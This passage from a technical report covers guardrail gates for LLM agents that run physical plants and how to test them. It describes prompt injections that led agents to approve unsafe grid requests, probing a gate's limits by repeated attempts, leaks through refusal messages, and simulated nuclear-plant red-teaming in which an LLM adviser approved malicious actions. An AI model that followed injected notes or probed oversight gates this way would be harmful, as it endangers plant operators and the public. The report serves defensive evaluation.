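| RTBAS with a second LLM | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with a trained network | 6 | 4 |

When RTBAS fails to ask the user a question it should have asked, the usual result is a failed task rather than a leaked secret. If the system wrongly hides a card number, the agent can't book the flight, but it can't reveal the number either. RTBAS can therefore use a fallible model to estimate what to hide, while ordinary code enforces the labels. On AgentDojo without attacks, the two versions of RTBAS reduced task completion by 10 and 7.4 percent.

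*Sightline* (2026) describes a newer method that estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. It removed more unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives and kept the labels on almost all attack flows. It cannot guarantee that sensitive information is protected, because a wrong estimate can remove a label that should have blocked the message.

All these systems depend on correct labels. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, RTBAS didn't track an injection because the text containing it was labelled "trusted". Labelling is easier for the tank than for an office, because the tank has only a few data sources and their readers rarely change. The owner can also approve exceptions, such as giving the supplier the card number. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) includes a step of this kind, in which a person consents to a particular disclosure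 of their data.

### What a refusal gives away

A guardrail can reveal information when it blocks a call. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to open a protected password file. The guardrail returns "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent learns that the file exists and can email that fact to an attacker. Label tracking misses the leak because the blocked call returned no data to label.

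At the tank, the message "Blocked: level below 30 percent" reveals both an interlock limit and the equipment's current state. In a home, "Blocked: nobody is in" would help a burglar.

Even if the guardrail replies only "Blocked", it can reveal its limits to an agent that keeps trying. Suppose an attacker knows that the highest permitted temperature is a whole number from 20 to 100. Each attempt can rule out about half of the 81 possibilities, so seven attempts are enough to find it. Probing a machine is riskier than probing a file system, though, because every accepted command changes the real temperature target and an operator may notice.

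Chinaei's system, ARM, records each refusal and treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a scripted test with no language model, ARM blocked the email about the password file, while a simpler check of the agent's history allowed it. But ARM can block an innocent message that follows a refusal, and it can miss a leak if the agent takes other steps before sending the email.

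Removing the reasons from refusals would disclose less, but the agent needs them to correct honest mistakes. A plant could instead label each refusal "plant staff only". The agent would still learn why the gate blocked its command, but the disclosure filter would stop any later free-text message to the supplier that might draw on the reason. The agent could still report a sticking valve through the fixed form, because code fills in that form. The gate should also alert an operator when a series of commands gets progressively closer to a limit.

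## Testing the guardrail and reading the results

A gate that blocks five bad commands in a demonstration may still release a sixth. Engineers need a planned test to measure how often that happens, but they have no standard one to copy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards agency NIST took comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, published a best-practice document that covers neither tests of agents nor red-teaming, in which testers attack a system's safeguards. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports on a later NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations designing their own tests.

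### Six stages of testing

| Stage | Example for the tank | What a pass can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Propose heating at levels of 29, 30 and 31 percent | The code follows the rule sheet | The rule sheet covers every hazard |
| Independent judge | Run every proposed command in a simulator that doesn't contain the rules | Released commands did no harm in the simulator | The simulator includes every hazard |
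| Ordinary work | Make 50 normal batches | The guardrail seldom gets in the way | It resists attacks |
| Attackers who know the rules | Give testers the rule sheet and a week | These testers found no gap | Nobody else will find one |
| False and missing data | Disconnect the level sensor, then freeze it at 70 percent | The gate fails closed without a reading | The gate notices every plausible false reading |
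| Hardware in the loop | Connect the gate to a real PLC that runs a simulated tank | Commands reach the right registers in time | Real valves and pipes behave like the simulation |

The most useful unit tests are just on either side of a limit, where a programmer may have typed "more than" instead of "at least". For a small rule sheet, an engineer can also test every combination of inputs. The tank's heating rules depend on the target, the level and whether the batch is mixed. If the target and level are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 101 × 101 × 2 = 20,402 combinations. At a millisecond per check, the gate can process them all in about 20 seconds. The sequence rule and the rate limit need separate tests with several commands in a row, including one test with a restart in the middle.

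Each test should check the reason for a block as well as the verdict. If the tank is both empty and unmixed, the gate blocks heating even if someone has deleted the level rule, because the mixing rule still applies. An overall score can also hide rules that do nothing. In the airline test in *Reason Less, Verify More*, one of four gates produced nearly all the improvement, so the result is weak evidence that the other three help.

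The judge determines whether a command was unsafe. For the tank, it could be a detailed simulator that reports whether the liquid overflowed, the liquid boiled, or the heater ran dry. The judge also has to run the blocked commands to identify which ones were blocked wrongly.

Testers also have to check the accuracy of whatever judges the runs. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a simulated plant to run PLC programs written by language models. They checked their benchmark with practitioner reviews, alternative correct programs and 542 targeted counterexamples. *ASEval* (2026) uses a language model to judge software agents and compares its verdicts with a person's labels on 200 recorded runs. The judge missed two of the 50 runs in which an attack had succeeded and raised a false alarm in five of the other 150. With such a judge, even a perfect guardrail would appear to fail in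 about 3 percent of runs. A simulator that measures the liquid level doesn't have this problem, but its results can still be wrong if, for example, it uses the wrong pipe diameter.

When testing the guardrail on ordinary work, the engineer should count wrongly blocked commands and finished batches separately, since an agent may never recover from a single wrong block. The test commands should come from the plant's own log, in roughly their usual proportions, because a test with only easy commands understates the false-block rate and one with only borderline commands overstates it.

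Attackers should work both through the agent and by sending commands straight to the gate. If they only go through the agent, a careful agent can hide the gate's weaknesses by not passing on unsafe commands. Attackers also need time to adapt, because this can change the results substantially. When they adapted to Xia's meter gate, its unsafe-release rate rose from 3 to 20 percent.

A failed attack is good evidence that a gate is safe only if the same attackers would have beaten a bad gate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers an attack procedure that succeeds against 90 percent of bad systems and 10 percent of good ones. Kaur calculates that one failure of that procedure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passed prompts on an ordinary benchmark where a bad system fails once in 1,000 prompts and a good one once in 2,000. An engineer can estimate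 the attackers' skill by giving them a copy of the gate with one rule removed, without telling them. If they don't find the gap, their failure to beat the real gate is weak evidence that it is safe.

Missing, outdated and malformed readings are easy to test because the gate should always block a heating command when it receives one. A level reading frozen at 70 percent is harder to test because a gate with one sensor can't detect it, so the result depends on the thermal cut-out.

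Hardware-in-the-loop testing finds errors in the parts that a pure simulation replaces, such as a register that operates the wrong valve. *PLCBench* studies attacks this way, with a real PLC, a simulated process that responds to it and fixed code that evaluates the outcome. Many gates haven't been tested this way. *APEXA* (2026), which describes an agent for an X-ray research facility, reports that no forbidden motor command passed its gate in a suite of 200. However, the motor controller was simulated, so the result doesn't show whether the real motor would stop in time.

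### When the gate's own rules label the cases

TwinGridShield got its perfect score on cases labelled with the gate's own grid model and limits, and a test like that is a good unit test but a poor measure of safety.

A milder version of the same problem arises when engineers improve the rules using the same cases on which they later report results. Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 174 pattern rules that check software agents' actions, such as deleting a database.

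| Test cases | Dangerous actions that the rules missed |
|---|---|
| Used to tune the rules | 6.2% |
| Written independently, but used to add missing rules | 6.1% |
| Never used for the rules | 52.9% (46 of 87) |

The last set also covers subjects the rules were not written for, such as cloud accounts, so the jump isn't due only to new cases. But installing a new pump also takes a plant beyond what its rules were written for. An engineer should keep some test cases from whoever writes the rules. Once a case has led to a new rule, it's still useful for checking that the gap stays closed, but it no longer counts as unseen.

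### When the guard denies everything

The false-block rate immediately exposes a gate that blocks every command, as does the paired score that Taukoor and colleagues use.

A guard's score can also improve when it refers actions to a person. One of the language models in Yang's test answered "review" for 47 of 560 dangerous actions. The model missed 1.4 percent of the dangerous actions if these referrals count as caught, and 9.8 percent if they count as missed. The choice of counting method reversed five of the study's conclusions, every time in favour of the model that referred the most cases. Neither method is right for every plant, because reviewers catch only some of the dangerous actions they receive. A report should therefore list referrals separately.

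### What zero failures can prove

If a gate's true unsafe-release rate is *p*, the probability that it releases no unsafe commands in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 500 tests and a rate of 0.6 percent, this is 0.994<sup>500</sup>, or about 5 percent. So a perfect score in 500 tests is barely compatible with a rate of 0.6 percent, and a much higher rate is implausible.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication: the upper limit is about 3/*n* when *n* is more than 30. Rafy uses a slightly more cautious formula, the Wilson interval. With zero failures, its 95 percent upper bound is

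3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

The last column applies this bound to a plant whose agent makes 1,000 unsafe proposals a year.

| Unsafe commands released in the test | 95% upper bound | Unsafe commands the gate might release in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 16.1% | up to 161 |
| 0 of 100 | 3.7% | up to 37 |
| 0 of 500 | 0.76% | up to 8 |
| 0 of 4,000 | 0.10% | up to 1 |

The true number may be zero in every row, but after 20 clean tests, an engineer deciding how strong the next layer of protection must be can't rule out 161 releases. *Physical AI* (2026) gives 13.9 percent for 20 tests because it uses a one-sided bound. Switching formulas changes the result much less than increasing the number of tests from 20 to 500.

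Only trials that contain an unsafe command must count toward the bound on the unsafe-release rate. Rafy reports a bound of 0.76 percent from 500 attacked trials, but only 421 of them contained an unsafe proposal. The correct bound is therefore 0.90 percent, or up to nine unsafe releases a year. Obi and colleagues measured a rate of 0 percent for SafeGate on 100 unsafe tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 3.7 percent even on similar tasks.

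The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A deterministic gate always returns the same verdict for the same command in the same state, so if an engineer repeats that test 500 times, *n* is still 1. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can also be related in less obvious ways, such as by sharing a set-up or an operator.

Finally, the tested commands must resemble those the gate will receive. Kaur adds that a pass must reflect a general property, not just success on the particular examples. An attacker violates both conditions. The 0.76 percent is a share of the test cases, not an independent chance for each command, so an attacker who has found one gap could get all 1,000 commands through it.

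Clean results are especially weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that 299 clean tests are enough to keep the chance of wrongly approving a system with a 1 percent failure rate below 5 percent. But 520 clean tests can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in 1,000 cases from one that fails once in 2,000, because the worse system would pass all 520 tests 77 percent as often as the better one. For failures this rare, it makes more sense to read the rules, test all combinations where possible and keep an independent safety system.

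### Capable agents with and without a gate

In use, a gate receives only what the agent proposes, so its value depends on how careful the agent already is. Xia tested this on the simulated solar grid with three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The agents decided whether solar installations could feed more power into the grid. They could run the state estimate, predict a request's effect, read customers' independent meters and try out part of the request. They could then approve, reduce or reject the request, or refer it to a person.

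The 1,500 episodes took place on 4 November 2026. The data were correct in some, an attacker had falsified the solar reports in others, and in the rest the records put a solar installation on the wrong phase. Without any gate or instructions to verify, the agents read the independent meters in 89 to 100 percent of episodes, depending on the model. They found that the readings were higher than the estimate and cut, rejected or referred the requests. Xia had expected them to fail in the same way as the simulation gate, because they worked from the same false estimate. Under false data alone, none of 174 unsafe requests ended in a violation. A simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request.

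An injected note weakened this habit. It appeared to come from the company that manages the solar installations and stated that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the installations that made the request, not where the simulation predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Wrong phase records caused another five violations, four by Haiku and one by Sonnet.

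Xia then applied the independent-meter gate to the decisions the agents had made. Violations fell from eight to one. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but there are too few cases to compare the models. The agents didn't know about the gate, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would check less carefully if they could rely on one.

Putting the gate's rules in the prompt worked less well. With the rules in the prompt, no model approved an unsafe request in full under false data, even with the note. But with wrong phase records, violations rose from five to seven, which could be chance. The rules in the prompt were simpler than the gate's statistical tests, and a program that followed these simpler rules exactly let through 6 of 23 unsafe requests.

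When the data were correct and the requests were safe, the agents' own caution reduced the power granted more than the gate did. The agents granted only 68 to 76 percent of the power requested, and the gate lowered this by at most four percentage points. With the same gate, the simple program granted 96 percent but caused more violations than the agents did.

In a second study, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version, the models could choose whether to use it, and in the other, the grid accepted only approvals that the tool had verified. The table shows the number of violations among 164 unsafe requests, including repeats.

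| Who decided | Episodes with the checker used when optional | Violations when optional | Violations when mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| A program that never calls the checker | 0% | 72 | 0 |

Making the checker mandatory didn't reduce the models' violations, because the checker had approved all but one of them. The exception was a small overshoot during one of its own trial steps. Haiku's and Sonnet's 23 approvals without the checker caused no violations. Most of the checker's mistakes involved wrong phase records. It approved 44 of 135 unsafe settings after trying a quarter of the change, but only 1 of 119 after trying half. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because it used the smaller trial when the voltage was closer to the limit. Still, a better trial step would probably have helped these agents more than a stricter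 requirement.

A plant with a capable agent still has reason to make the gate mandatory, because the agent could stop checking. The last row of the table shows what can happen then, perhaps after an injection that works better than this note or a switch to a cheaper model. In that case, enforcement prevented all 72 violations, but it also stopped all work because the program never asked for verification. For Haiku and Sonnet, the requirement reduced the safe power they granted by five and two percentage points respectively, though these reductions could be due to chance. That is a small loss for a check that doesn't depend on the agent's habits. The results come from one family of models, one simulated grid and attackers who didn't adapt to the agents' checks.

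A gate's score when tested alone doesn't predict how much it will add to an LLM agent. Yang found that an extra set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, with referrals counted as misses. But these rules caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed. The basic rules were more useful. With referrals counted as catches, they missed 13.4 percent of dangerous actions alone, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of the models. Two models that each missed 10.5 percent alone missed 5.2 percent together, because they tended to fail on the same cases. Rules therefore seem to complement a model better than a second model does, at least when no attacker is looking for an action that gets past both.

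### Five agents in a simulated control room

Older and smaller models did much worse under sustained attack. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five LLM agents ran a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sent them messages over up to ten turns. The same model played the senior reactor operator, reactor operator, turbine operator, field operator and safety adviser. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. The simulator determined this from its own variables, without a language model as judge.

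Fixed code sorted every proposed action by its type, the system it affected and the plant's mode (normal, abnormal or emergency). Low-impact actions took effect directly. High-impact actions needed approval from a rule-based stand-in for a human supervisor, and the code always denied some actions, such as bypassing a safety system. These rules were active in every run, while Lee and colleagues varied two optional defences, the LLM safety adviser and a set of ten further guardrail layers.

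The table shows the share of attack sessions in which the plant lost a safety function, with about 72 sessions behind each figure.

| Optional defences | GPT-5.4 mini, normal start | Claude Haiku 4.5, normal start | GPT-5.4 mini, coolant leak | Claude Haiku 4.5, coolant leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 38.2% | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Adviser | 18.1% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Ten layers | 20.8% | 33.3% | 29.2% | 44.4% |
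| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% | 29.2% | 33.3% |

With both defences and a normal start, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in one session of 72, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than it did with no optional defences. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that the Claude adviser approved many malicious requests that the GPT adviser vetoed. A language-model adviser can be deceived along with the rest of the team. Lee and colleagues also suspect that some layers missed harmful turns because Claude wrote them as ordinary prose instead of structured actions. They ran each set-up with only one random seed, so the largest differences need to be checked with more runs.

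The attacker generated new messages for each model, so luck may explain part of the gap between the two models. When Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded sessions to four models, the models ranked in a different order.

| Model | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% |

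No session defeated all four models, but 50 defeated at least one. A panel that required all four models to approve every action would in theory have stopped all 50 attacks. Lee and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since an attacker could adapt to the panel. Such a panel would probably also block more safe actions.

The rule-based approvals were never switched off, so nobody can tell how many attacks they stopped. Their weakness is that they depend on the kind of action and the plant's general mode, and don't calculate what the action would do to the coolant level or the pressure. This makes them closer to Progent's permissions than to a command gate that checks the machine state. The plant is an abstract text simulation, so the percentages don't describe the risk at a real reactor.

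### What a test report should state

The unsafe-release rate and the false-block rate are best reported together, each with its number of cases. For example, *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system that controls what software agents may do, reports unauthorised effects in 0 of 119 attempts and false denials in 0 of 119. It treats tests with missing evidence as invalid and excludes them from the safety rates. If a crashed simulator counted as "no accident", more crashes would make the gate look safer.

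A reader also needs the following information to interpret the two rates:

- **The versions tested.** These include the rule sheet, the gate's code, the plant model and the language model. Yang requested one version of a model and received another in 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of these, only the record of which model had answered each call revealed the change.
- **The source of the cases and labels.** The report should name who wrote them, whether the rule writers had seen them, and whether the judge shares data or a model with the gate.
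- **The results for each rule.** A rule that never blocked anything in the test has not been shown to work.
- **The attackers' knowledge and time.** "No successful attacks" means more after a week with the rule sheet than after an hour without it.
- **The cases referred to a person.** The report should count them separately for safe and unsafe commands.
- **The equipment used.** A simulated controller, a real PLC and a real tank support different claims.

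For the tank, an invented summary could look like this:

```
Rule sheet 14, gate 2.3, real PLC, simulated tank
Unsafe commands released:  0 of 600  (95% upper bound 0.6%)
Safe commands blocked:     9 of 300  (3%; 95% interval 1.6 to 5.6%)
Batches completed:         48 of 50  (49 of 50 without the gate)
Invalid tests, excluded:   7  (simulator stopped)
Attackers:                 2 people, 5 days, with the rule sheet
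Labels:                    separate simulator, checked by a process engineer
Not tested:                two false sensors at once, worker opens the drain
```

The owner can see from the last line which accidents the thermal cut-out and the float switch may have to prevent without the gate. If an engineer changes a rule, the first three results no longer describe the gate in use, so someone has to run the tests again.
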